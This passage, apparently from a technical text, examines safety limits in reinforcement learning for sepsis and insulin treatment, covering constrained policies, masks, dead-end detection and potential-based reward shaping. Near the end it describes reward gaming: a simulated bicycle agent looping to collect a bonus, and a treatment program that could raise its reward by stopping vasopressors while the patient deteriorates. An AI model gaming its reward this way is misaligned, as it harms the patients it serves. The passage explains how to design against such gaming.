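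The objection is strongest when the patient can choose. If half the patients chose A and half chose B, survival and harm would be the same as with a coin toss, and nobody would receive a treatment they had rejected. But if 80% chose B, harm would reach 26%, and the hospital would have to override some patients' choices or abandon the limit. Many septic patients are too ill to choose, so relatives and doctors must decide for them, and they may find a coin toss hard to defend.

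Randomising treatment has one practical benefit. If the hospital records the probability of each treatment, the data are free of the unrecorded reasons that distort ordinary records. The antipsychotic trial's data were largely free of them too. This supports running a properly approved trial with consent, but it is a weak argument for randomising permanently to satisfy a limit.

The calculation is harder if a hospital rules out randomisation. Policy C does not score highest under any multiplier, so the algorithm has to compare single policies some other way. This is trivial with three policies, but with 750 states and 25 treatments there are $25^{750}$ possible policies.

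### A sepsis policy with two safety limits and a guard

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a CMDP from 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis in the MIMIC-III database. Its method, OGSRL, chooses a fluid volume and a maximum vasopressor dose for each four-hour window. The doses can take any value, whereas the AI Clinician chooses from 25 dose combinations.

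The reward in each window is 1 divided by the SOFA score, so it rises as organ failure improves, but it doesn't include survival. A one-point improvement counts much more for patients with low scores than for the sickest patients. Going from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while going from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008.

Yan and colleagues argue that a good SOFA score doesn't guarantee that a patient is safe throughout treatment, so they add two safety costs. A window is unsafe if oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, falls below 92%. It is also unsafe if urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour (35 mL an hour for a 70 kg patient), which can be an early sign of kidney injury. The two limits work well together because extra fluid may improve urine output but worsen oxygenation if it collects in the lungs, so a policy that gave too much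 fluid to protect the kidneys would be more likely to breach the oxygen limit. Neither cost detects when too much vasopressor deprives a finger or part of the gut of blood.

The third constraint keeps the policy near recorded care. A classifier $\hat g(s,a)$, which Yan and colleagues call a guardian, gives 1 when a combination of patient state and treatment is rare in the records and 0 otherwise. The full problem is

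$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\hat g}^\pi \le \bar c_{\hat g}, \quad V_{c_j}^\pi \le \bar c_j \ \text{ for both safety costs}$$

where each $V$ is an expected discounted total. In practice, the researchers estimated how densely the records covered each combination and set a cut-off so that a chosen share of the recorded combinations fell outside it. The guard therefore excludes some things doctors did, including any correct treatment of an unusual patient.

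The important part of this design is that it covers states as well as treatments. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) discourages only rare treatments, so a series of common ones can still lead patients into states with few records. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar weakness in the diabetes simulator, where penalising only unusual doses achieved almost nothing.

Yan and colleagues also prove that a policy satisfying the guard constraint stays within the recorded region with high probability, given enough data. The theorem as stated bounds the probability of a faulty guard by $\exp(-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha))$, but its proof gives $\exp(-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2)$, where $N$ is the number of recorded combinations and $\alpha_c-\alpha$ is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.01 and a 5% risk of error, the first bound requires 13 combinations and the second about 15,000. The hospital data are large enough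 for either, so the error may not matter much here. A bigger limitation is that the proof concerns a polynomial classifier, while the experiments used the density estimate. Even a perfect guard would only show that doctors had often given a treatment to similar patients, not whether it helped them.

### Results in simulated patients

To train the policies, Yan and colleagues built a simulator from the records. Given a patient's state and a proposed treatment, it finds the most similar recorded cases and uses what happened to those patients to predict the next state. They then compared policies trained with the safety limits, the guard, both or neither:

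| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality | Average change in fluid dose between windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | | 6.32% | 648 |
| No limits, no guard | 0.004% | none | 167,000 |
| Safety limits only | 0.004% | none | 49,200 |
| Guard only | 57.1% | 2.32% | 985 |
| Safety limits and guard | 54.9% | 1.38% | 647 |
| CQL with guard | 90.9% | 5.53% | 151 |

The policy with both protections had the lowest estimated mortality, 78% below the clinicians', and a cumulative reward 51% higher than theirs. It also spent 49.8% less time than the clinicians' patients in low-saturation states and 19.6% less in low-urine states. Some unsafe states remain, which is compatible with the CMDP because it only restricts the average number of unsafe windows. Yan and colleagues give the thresholds that make a window unsafe but not the values of the limits $\bar c_j$, so a reader can't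 tell how many unsafe windows the policy was allowed.

The row for safety limits alone is the most informative in the table. If the fluid figures are in millilitres, as the clinicians' value suggests, this policy changed the fluid dose by an average of 49 litres from one four-hour window to the next, which no patient could receive. Yet Yan and colleagues report that the policy reduced the number of unsafe states in the simulation. The likely reason is that the simulator has no records of such doses or their consequences, so it predicts outcomes from the nearest cases, patients who received a large but survivable amount. A safety limit calculated from records is therefore meaningful only when combined with something like the guard.

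The limits seem to have added less once the guard was in place. The guard-only policy reduced low-urine states by 19.0%, almost the same as the 19.6% with both the guard and the limits. CQL with the guard reduced low-saturation states the most, by 59.4%, even though it had no saturation limit, but it increased low-urine states. These comparisons are imperfect because the policies also used different learning algorithms.

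The mortality estimates deserve little confidence because the policies were optimised and evaluated in the same kind of simulator, built from the records. Training rewards a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors as well as for choosing better treatments, and the evaluation counts both as improvements.

The table shows signs of such a bias. Every policy with a mortality estimate beat the clinicians, including one that agreed with them 91% of the time. The clinicians' figure does not vary across the five training runs, which suggests that it came from counting deaths in the records. If so, any undercounting of deaths by the simulator would look like a benefit of the policy. Running an imitation of the clinicians' policy through the simulator would test this. If its estimated mortality were also well below 6.32%, the simulator would be responsible for much of the gain.

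The simulation also stopped after about three days, so the 6.32% mortality probably leaves out most of the deaths that occur within 90 days. In the AI Clinician's cohort from the same database, 18.9% of patients had died by day 90.

Agreement with clinicians is hard to interpret too. Yan and colleagues represented each treatment as a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor, and counted two treatments as the same if the distance between the pairs was below a threshold they don't report. Unless they rescaled the doses first, a difference of 100 mL of fluid would change the distance more than any realistic difference in vasopressor.

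### What the limits take for granted

Limits contain value judgements, just as weights do. In the three-policy example, lowering the harm limit from 20% to 15% reduces the best achievable survival from 82% to 81%. Clinical guidelines can help define low saturation, but they don't specify how many low readings are acceptable in exchange for a better chance of living. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a test environment for treatment policies, contains a similar judgement. It counts how many of three safety criteria a patient violates, the main one based on lactate, and by default gives each violation the same weight.

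Still, a limit is easier to debate than a penalty. A hospital committee can discuss whether 20 serious harms in 100 patients is too many, but few people could say whether the penalty for a harm should be 30 points or 40. The committee can then use the multiplier to see how much its choice reduces survival.

The less obvious problem is that a limit gives no credit for reducing harm below it. Suppose researchers discovered a policy D with 81.9% survival and 2% harm. Most people would probably want every patient to receive it. The CMDP's solution would assign D to 36% of patients and B to the rest, raising survival to 83.3% and harm to the permitted 20%. Compared with giving everyone D, between one and two more patients in every hundred would survive, but 18 more would be seriously harmed. If a hospital wants less harm than the limit allows, the reward has to penalize harm as well.

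Designers can also infer limits from what doctors did. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) does this to prevent excessive doses and abrupt changes. Inferring limits saves designers from writing down every common-sense rule, but the records are ambiguous. If they don't show why doctors so often left very low blood pressure untreated, a program could classify this as safe.

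A single threshold will also be wrong for some patients. Doctors often aim for a saturation of 88% to 92% in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, because too much oxygen can harm them, so the 92% rule would label correct care as unsafe. A patient whose kidneys failed years ago will produce little urine at any dose.

Pulse oximeters estimate saturation by shining light through the skin, and they tend to read too high in patients with darker skin. If the device reads 93% when the true value is 89%, the window counts as safe and the multiplier doesn't rise. The average across the hospital could satisfy the limit while these patients regularly fell below it. The records include oxygen pressure from arterial blood samples, which would allow a check, but doctors take those samples less often.

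Four-hour windows also miss rapid changes, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* warns that a patient can become unsafe between two decisions. A twenty-minute drop in oxygen saturation, for example, can harm the patient without appearing in a four-hour summary.

A doctor who sees a saturation of 88% will usually turn up the oxygen or adjust the ventilator. OGSRL can do neither, because its actions are limited to fluid and vasopressor, and the oxygen setting and ventilator use appear only in the patient's state. The predicted improvement in saturation may therefore come partly from oxygen or ventilator changes made by the doctors in the records. If patients given a certain fluid dose often had their oxygen increased too, the simulator would predict that the fluid itself raises saturation.

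One of the study's measures counts a response to low oxygen saturation or low urine output as appropriate if the policy increases treatment. But more fluid can be the wrong treatment for a patient whose lungs are already full of it. The policy with safety limits and no guard, which made the impossible fluid changes, scored best on this measure.

Limits that the available treatments can't meet also disrupt the learning. If no combination of fluid and vasopressor brings the expected number of low-saturation windows under the limit, the multiplier rises in every round. Eventually the penalty outweighs the reward so heavily that the program selects treatments only to reduce low-saturation windows, regardless of organ failure. Kushwaha and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that at least one policy satisfies all the limits, but a hospital would need to check that assumption.

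The state's 13 features also exclude blood pressure, although low blood pressure is the main reason doctors give vasopressors. Yan and colleagues kept variables that were correlated with the SOFA score, and blood pressure may have failed that test because treatment keeps it close to normal in very sick patients. The database contains blood pressure, but the model has no access to it, so it treats two patients with pressures of 50 and 80 as identical if their other features match.

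Estimating costs from old records is difficult even with a complete state. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) describe off-policy estimates as highly unstable and report that Lagrangian methods can oscillate or produce policies that earn almost no reward. An error in the estimated cost distorts the multiplier, which then distorts the next policy. Their practical method avoids estimating the cost in every round by choosing among a few fixed multipliers, and two were enough for good results on benchmark tasks. In the three-policy example, multipliers of 0 and 0.5 would be enough, since they produce B and A respectively, and the right mixture of the two policies meets the limit.

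A user can request a high return and a low cost from a decision transformer, but the network learns to match both numbers rather than to treat the cost as a ceiling. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the upper bound on the gap between the request and the result grows with $(1/\alpha_F + 2)H^2$, where $\alpha_F$ is the share of recorded treatment courses with the requested combination of return and cost, and $H$ is the number of decisions. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 8.5 times as large. They add a penalty that adjusts to the estimated cost, which improved results on non-medical benchmarks. Hospitals would most want to request excellent recovery with hardly any harm in very sick patients, but that combination may have the fewest recorded examples.

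### When a few patients bear most of the harm

An average can hide a very unequal distribution. Suppose a hospital allows an average of one low-saturation window out of 20 per patient. The table shows four ways such windows could be distributed among 100 patients.

| Distribution of low-saturation windows | Average per patient | Patients with more than 4 | Average among the worst-off 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
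| 1 window for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 windows for 5 patients, none for the rest | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 windows for 2 patients, none for the rest | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 windows for 2 patients, none for the rest | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

All four satisfy the average limit, although in the second row five patients are short of oxygen for more than three days.

A chance constraint limits how many patients may suffer more than a stated amount. If $C$ is one patient's total cost, it requires

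$$\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$$

With $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.02$, at most 2% of patients may have more than four low-saturation windows. Of the four rows, only the second fails. The right treatment can now depend on the past, because one more low-saturation window would put a patient who has already had four over the limit, while another patient with identical current readings may have had none. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore allows the policy to use the patient's history as well as the present state.

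Yan and colleagues wanted a chance constraint for their guard, so that most patients would never leave the recorded region. They considered this too hard to optimise directly, so they limited the expected number of departures instead. Ignoring discounting, this works because every patient who leaves accounts for at least one departure. If 100 patients have five departures among them, at most five patients left. But the substitute is stricter than the original, because each window spent outside counts as a departure. If five patients left and stayed outside for 20 windows each, the average would be 1 departure per patient, twenty times the 0.05 needed to guarantee the 5% limit. The method suits rare events, but low saturation is common in intensive care, and its expected count probably could not be reduced to 0.05 per patient. The saturation and urine limits in OGSRL therefore still apply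 to averages.

Under a chance constraint, further harm to a patient doesn't count once that patient has passed the threshold. The third and fourth rows of the table are therefore equivalent under the constraint, though the two affected patients have 20 bad windows each in one row and five each in the other. A policy could satisfy the constraint by neglecting patients who had already exceeded four bad windows and concentrating on the rest.

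Tail-risk constraints correct this by limiting the average harm among the worst-off patients. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, which Kushwaha and colleagues list among the risk-sensitive alternatives to an ordinary expected cost:

$$\text{CVaR}_{q}(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

With $q = 0.95$, this is the average cost among the worst-off 5% of patients, shown in the last column of the table. In the third row, the minimum is at $\eta = 0$, which gives $0.4/0.05 = 8$. A limit of 4 would reject the second and third rows and accept the other two. Extra harm to any of the worst-off patients always raises the measure, so it creates no incentive to give up on them.

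For sepsis, a tail limit seems closest to what a clinician means by safe, but it is also the hardest to verify. Even if none of 300 patients suffers severe harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 1%. All 300 must be patients whose recorded care matched the new policy, and importance sampling often has far fewer. A simulator can generate any number of patient courses, but the one Yan and colleagues used predicts the most likely next state, which is seldom a sudden collapse. Simulated patients would therefore collapse less often than real ones, and a dangerous policy could satisfy a tail limit checked on them.

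## Forbidden doses and irreversible decline: limits the policy may not cross

A hospital can check a tail limit only by counting the patients who came to harm. For some hazards, it can more simply remove the dangerous dose from the treatments the program can recommend. Before the program advises on any patient, engineers can run it on every patient state and confirm that it never recommends that dose.

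Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can accept the penalty in return for other rewards. In the retrained AI Clinician, for example, a biased estimate of survival could outweigh the 30-point penalty. A limit on the average across patients lets some receive the dangerous dose as long as enough others don't. Setting that limit to zero would fix this in theory, but the multiplier that weights violations can then only rise, and the program keeps choosing the dose until the multiplier is high enough. A hard limit removes the dose before the program compares treatments, so the program cannot choose it, however large its estimated benefit.

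### Masks and safe sets

An action mask lists the permitted treatments $A(s)$ for each patient state. The program sets the probability of everything else to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)} \ \text{ if } a \in A(s), \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If a policy gives a high dose to 60% of similar patients, a moderate dose to 30% and nothing to 10%, a ban on the high dose raises the other two shares to 75% and 25%. A program that can choose any dose, like OGSRL, could instead reduce a forbidden dose to the nearest permitted one. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a similar safety layer for the forces in a robot's joints.

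A mask can use the patient's own blood pressure, even if the policy was learned for a whole group of patients. It therefore avoids the dilution that probably weakened the penalties in the retrained AI Clinician.

The program should also know about the mask while it is learning. Suppose treatment X leads to 90% survival if a high dose follows and 60% if a low dose follows, while treatment Y leads to 80% with a low dose. A program trained without the mask starts with X. If the hospital bans the high dose only at the bedside, the patient then gets X and a low dose, with 60% survival. A program trained with the mask chooses Y, because it counts only permitted treatments when it values the next state:

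$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a')$$

Some harmful states result from several doses that each looked acceptable. A safe state set deals with this by permitting an action only if some continuation stays inside the set. The calculation starts with all acceptable states, $K_0$, and repeatedly removes those from which no action is certain to keep the patient inside:

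$$K_{n+1} = \{\, s \in K_n : \text{some } a \text{ has } \Pr(s' \in K_n \mid s,a) = 1 \,\}$$

When nothing more drops out, the remaining set is $K$, and the mask permits only actions that are certain to lead back into it.

For example, suppose each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and the lowest acceptable level is 70. A patient at 150 can safely take two units, or one if an earlier unit has yet to act. A patient at 110 with two units still to act is in range now but heading for 30, and the insulin can't be removed. Eating enough sugar to raise glucose by 45 would bring the lowest point up to 75. This patient is inside the safe set if the program can recommend eating, but outside it if the program controls only insulin.

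In intensive care, the same calculation often produces an empty set. A patient with septic shock may arrive with a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg, so a set with a minimum of 65 excludes her before the first decision. Even a patient who starts inside the set has no treatment that is certain to keep her there. The hospital could accept a 95% chance of staying inside at each step, but that guarantees only a 54% chance of staying inside for all of 12 decisions.

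The program controls doses directly but can only influence how the patient responds. The treatment-planning example in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues reflects this by setting a fixed maximum for every dose but only limiting the probability of death. For the same reason, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* treats high lactate as a cost rather than a forbidden state.

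### Medical dead-ends in sepsis

A hospital that cannot keep patients within a healthy range might still avoid treatments that leave them impossible to save. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a dead-end as a state from which death is certain whatever treatment follows. A patient may spend many hours in a dead-end before dying.

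To find dead-ends, they give the program a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The best achievable value of a treatment, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is then minus the probability of death if the best possible care follows it. That probability has three parts:

$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = F_D(s,a) + P_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a)$$

$F_D$ is the probability that the patient dies at the next step, and $P_D$ that the patient enters a dead-end. $M_D$ is the probability that the patient reaches a state with some hope but dies later despite the best care. Since $M_D$ cannot be negative, $F_D + P_D$ is at most $-Q_D^*$. Fatemi and colleagues therefore cap the probability of giving each treatment:

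$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

A treatment with an 80% risk of causing death or a dead-end can go to at most 20% of patients in that state. The cap is zero, a true ban, only for a treatment after which death is certain.

The cap is both too loose and too strict as a rule for running a policy. If one treatment leads to death in 30% of cases and another in 5%, the policy may still give the worse one to 70% of patients. If the only two available treatments each carry a 60% risk of death, each is capped at 40%, and no policy can satisfy both caps because the probabilities of choosing them must add up to 100%. In a dead-end, every cap is zero. Fatemi and colleagues use the estimates to warn doctors about treatments and patient states, and say the warnings should not become binary decisions to treat or not to treat.

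They tested the method on 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. The program used 44 measurements, four-hour steps and the usual 25 dose combinations. A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for survival, estimated the chance of recovery. Perfect estimates of the two probabilities would add up to one, so the second network served as a check on the first. A treatment got a red flag if the estimated risk of death was at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery at most 75%. A state got one if the median estimates across all 25 treatments met the same thresholds.

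Fatemi and colleagues chose these thresholds to separate patients who died from those who survived. The thresholds are far from the value that would indicate certain death. They are not true percentages, because training used extra copies of the last step before death and neural networks make errors.

Of the 2,942 test patients, 282 died and 2,660 survived. The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of non-survivors as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If these dead-end rates apply to all the test patients, the method classified about eight patients who died and five who lived as being in a dead-end. The five were errors, because a patient who lived cannot have been in a dead-end.

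Fatemi and colleagues also examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. Survivors and non-survivors had similar SOFA scores and similar estimated values beforehand, and both began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag. Doctors increased both drugs sharply at about the same time. The researchers conclude that the two groups were not inherently different and that treatment may have contributed to the decline. The timing fits that explanation, but doctors may instead have increased the drugs because they saw patients getting worse. The groups may also have differed in how ill they were, in ways the chart data didn't capture.

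The best argument for the method is that records may contain enough evidence to rule out a bad treatment even when they can't identify the best one. That is plausible when a treatment's harm is large and well documented. But the learning problem is almost the same as the AI Clinician's. Without discounting, both rewards rank treatments in the same order, so the dead-end network has the same bias. In the earlier example of 200 patients with identical charts, the network would give the high dose a red flag for an estimated 42% risk of death but would not flag the low dose, although the dose made no difference.

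*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found a related problem in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The final reward included the effect of severity on outcome, which made a learned treatment policy look better than it was. Its checklist for such studies includes removing the part of the reward that severity explains. A study of dead-ends could do the same, but only for severity that doctors recorded.

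The definition of death adds another error. Fatemi and colleagues defined it by the last record of each non-survivor, including patients who asked to stop treatment or whose doctors disconnected life support. If doctors always withdraw treatment from patients in a certain state, everyone in that state dies, and the program learns that the state is a dead-end, even though some of those patients might have lived with continued care. If doctors then withdrew treatment because the program had flagged the state, the records would contain more deaths that appear to confirm the flag.

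### Warning earlier

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) replaced the average estimate with the conditional value at risk from the previous section, which is the average over the worst outcomes. They also added the penalty that conservative Q-learning (CQL) places on rarely used treatments. They used hourly records of 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, 836 of whom died. The table gives the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a method that flags patients at random and 1 for one that perfectly separates survivors from patients who died.

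| | Average outcome | Worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the CQL penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| With the CQL penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Flags came about ten hours earlier on average than with the 2021 method. They also came earlier for survivors, by a similar amount, so part of the gain is probably due to a more sensitive alarm. The areas under the curve are a fairer comparison because they cover every threshold, and they show a real improvement, but the CQL penalty alone produces about four-fifths of it.

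Attention to the worst outcomes also seems unlikely to explain the rest of the improvement. Each patient either dies or survives, so if the risk of death is $p$, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is $-\min(1,\, p/0.1)$. This ranks patients in the same order as $p$ until the risk reaches 10%, after which everyone gets −1, so with perfect estimates it could not separate survivors from non-survivors any better than $p$ does. The improvement more likely comes from steadier estimates. Applied literally, the new measure would also set the cap to zero for every treatment with a risk of 10% or more, which could rule out every treatment in severe sepsis.

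Killian and colleagues make no claim that the flagged treatments caused the deaths. Neither study tested whether warnings changed what doctors did.

The move to hourly records seems sensible. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared several intervals and found that policies learned at one or two hours had the best overall performance and stability. Any fixed interval can still cause problems at the bedside, where clinicians make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found in a simulated trial that policies trained on records resampled to fixed steps adapted poorly to irregular timing. Tests on records processed in the same way did not detect the problem.

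### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin pumps already use hard limits. A pump can have a maximum dose, and low-glucose suspension stops the insulin when a sensor reading falls below a threshold, regardless of the controller's output. Suspension works well as a hard rule because low glucose is measurable and stopping insulin for a short time is nearly always safe.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated patients to test whether learned controllers need such protection. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect average safety limits, each on one patient per group, and then tested them on nine others. The controllers recommended meals and insulin doses on top of a fixed background supply of insulin. The main measure was the percentage of time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The last three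 columns show how many percentage points a safety filter, or shield, added to this percentage for new patients.

| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Type 1, with shield | Type 2 with pump, with shield | Type 2 without pump, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
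| Constrained Update Projection | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points on new patients, so satisfying a limit in training did not make them safe elsewhere. The size of the loss is less informative because training on a single patient is unusually demanding, and because the figures reflect both the new patients and a longer test, which lasted seven days where training episodes lasted one.

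The shield applies different rules at different glucose levels. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks all insulin and orders sugar without using a forecast. At 80 or above, it forecasts glucose for each of the controller's preferred actions and penalises those likely to take the patient too low or too high. Between 60 and 80 it does not intervene, because small forecast errors had led to repeated, unnecessary doses of sugar. The clinical limit for low glucose is 70, so the strict rule starts only after glucose is already low.

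The forecast-based part subtracts a finite penalty from a risky dose's log-probability, so the controller can still choose that dose. Suppose the controller gives a risky dose 99% of the time and a safe one 1%. A penalty of 5 would still leave the risky dose with a 40% probability. If every candidate gets the same penalty, rescaling restores the original probabilities, so the shield has no effect when all the options look dangerous.

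Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high with probability $1-\alpha$, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with at least the same probability. But the forecast has to be this accurate for the doses that pass, and accuracy over all doses doesn't ensure that. If a poor controller proposes 100 doses that would all cause low glucose and the forecast misses one, the error rate is only 1%, but the one dose that passes is unsafe.

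The forecasts were also unusually accurate, with an average error of 2.8 mg/dL over two hours. Real glucose sensors are typically off by 8% to 10%, which is at least 10 mg/dL at a reading of 130. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

The shield helped most of the controllers, but somewhat less than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, but the eight published gains average 4.5. Leaving out the two algorithms that did slightly worse with the shield raises the average to about 6.1. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, three controllers kept glucose in range for longer with the shield, but glucose also varied more.

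Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed thresholds for glucose and active insulin, modelled on low-glucose suspension. It often made control worse than no shield at all. Its corrections for high glucose overshot and caused low glucose, and the sugar given in response raised glucose again. This is a good argument against rules that add insulin automatically, but not against suspension, which only withholds insulin. The fixed rules sometimes did better than the forecast-based shield when the controller was very poor, because the forecast-based shield can only choose among actions the controller proposes.

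*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes another controller, which combines fixed guardrails with a conformal check on every dose. A conformal check uses past forecast errors to set the margin of error for the next forecast. The paper reports more stable and safer glucose control. Kwon and colleagues caution that guarantees of this kind often fail when patients differ from those whose data were used to set the margin, and a new patient's response to insulin is unknown.

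### Missing rules, exceptions and empty masks

A mask covers only the hazards that somebody wrote down. The four sepsis hazards defined by Festor and colleagues don't include fluid for patients with heart failure, so a mask built from them would allow it. It would also allow a token dose of vasopressor for a very low blood pressure, as the penalties would. Learned limits such as dead-ends can catch hazards that nobody foresaw, but they may also forbid good treatments that doctors reserved for the sickest patients.

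Sensible rules can conflict. Suppose a septic patient has severe heart failure, and one rule forbids giving her fluid. Vasopressors have already cut off the blood supply to her fingers, so a second rule forbids more of them. Her blood pressure is 50, so a third rule forbids withholding both. All 25 dose combinations break at least one rule. The mask's formula then divides zero by zero, and a program that uses large finite penalties in place of zeros returns its original recommendation, as though no rule applied.

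A system therefore needs a fallback that its designers choose in advance. For low glucose this is easy, since stopping insulin and giving sugar is safe for almost everybody. Sepsis has no equivalent, because giving nothing is also dangerous. The program could keep the present doses and call a doctor, though there may not be much time if blood pressure is falling. It could also rank the rules and break the least important one, which in this case might mean giving a small amount of fluid. But ranking the rules requires judging which harm is worse, which is the trade-off the hard limits were meant to avoid.

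Documented exceptions address rules that are right for most patients but wrong for a few. A doctor who wants to keep a patient's blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage could lift the limit for that patient and record why. The program still could not lift the limit itself, and the records would include the reason for the exception, which was missing from earlier studies. Zhao asks researchers to state which safety rules are inviolable, when clinicians can override a policy and how the analysis will treat overrides.

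This works only if exceptions are rare. If doctors kept to the practice Festor and colleagues found, a ban on leaving a mean arterial pressure below 55 untreated would require a written exception for more than half of such readings, and doctors would soon enter reasons without thinking. A rule with that many exceptions needs a better definition of the hazard before it becomes a hard limit.

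## Rewarding improvement along the way without changing the goal

Even when dangerous doses are banned, the program must still learn which of the permitted doses save lives, and a survival reward that comes long after the doses gives it little information about which ones helped. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, add that survival is also a noisy measure of the quality of care, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, for a falling SOFA score or a recovering blood pressure, so that the program gets some feedback after every dose.

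An extra reward can draw a program away from its original goal. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment in which a program was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The designers added a seemingly reasonable reward, and the program learned to ride in a loop to collect it repeatedly.

### A bonus that cancels out

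Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher the better the state looks. Each step then earns, on top of the original reward,

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Their theorem says that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof adds up the extra rewards over a whole course of treatment:

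$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the patient's starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. If treatment never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

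The same sum, started from a later state, shows what happens to the value of a single treatment:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

A potential that depends only on the patient's state lowers the estimated value of every treatment in that state by the same amount, so the best treatment stays the best. A potential that also depends on the treatment would shift these values by different amounts. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the program must then add the potential back before it chooses a treatment.

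*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about how states follow one another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by describing all the changes that are harmless in a given task.

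Getting the form right is difficult. One published method learned its potential from whatever advice an expert gave, and it came with what was meant to be a proof that the optimal policy could not change. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the program with an inferior policy. Their correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.

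### A patient who improves and relapses

If the potential is minus the SOFA score and there is no discounting, the extra reward for each step is the fall in the score. The agent gains 4 points when a patient's score falls from 10 to 6, and loses those 4 points if the score returns to 10.

A bonus given only for improvement adds 4 points for the same cycle and subtracts nothing when the patient worsens. After three cycles the total is 12 points, although the patient is as ill as at the start. A steady recovery from 10 to 0 adds only 10 points.

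A program could produce such cycles without curing anybody. The SOFA score gives 3 or 4 points to a patient on norepinephrine but at most 1 for low blood pressure without a vasopressor. Stopping the drug therefore improves the score even if the patient's blood pressure collapses. With an improvement-only bonus, the program gains reward every time it stops the drug. With the potential-based reward, it also gains reward for stopping the drug but loses the same amount when it starts the drug again.

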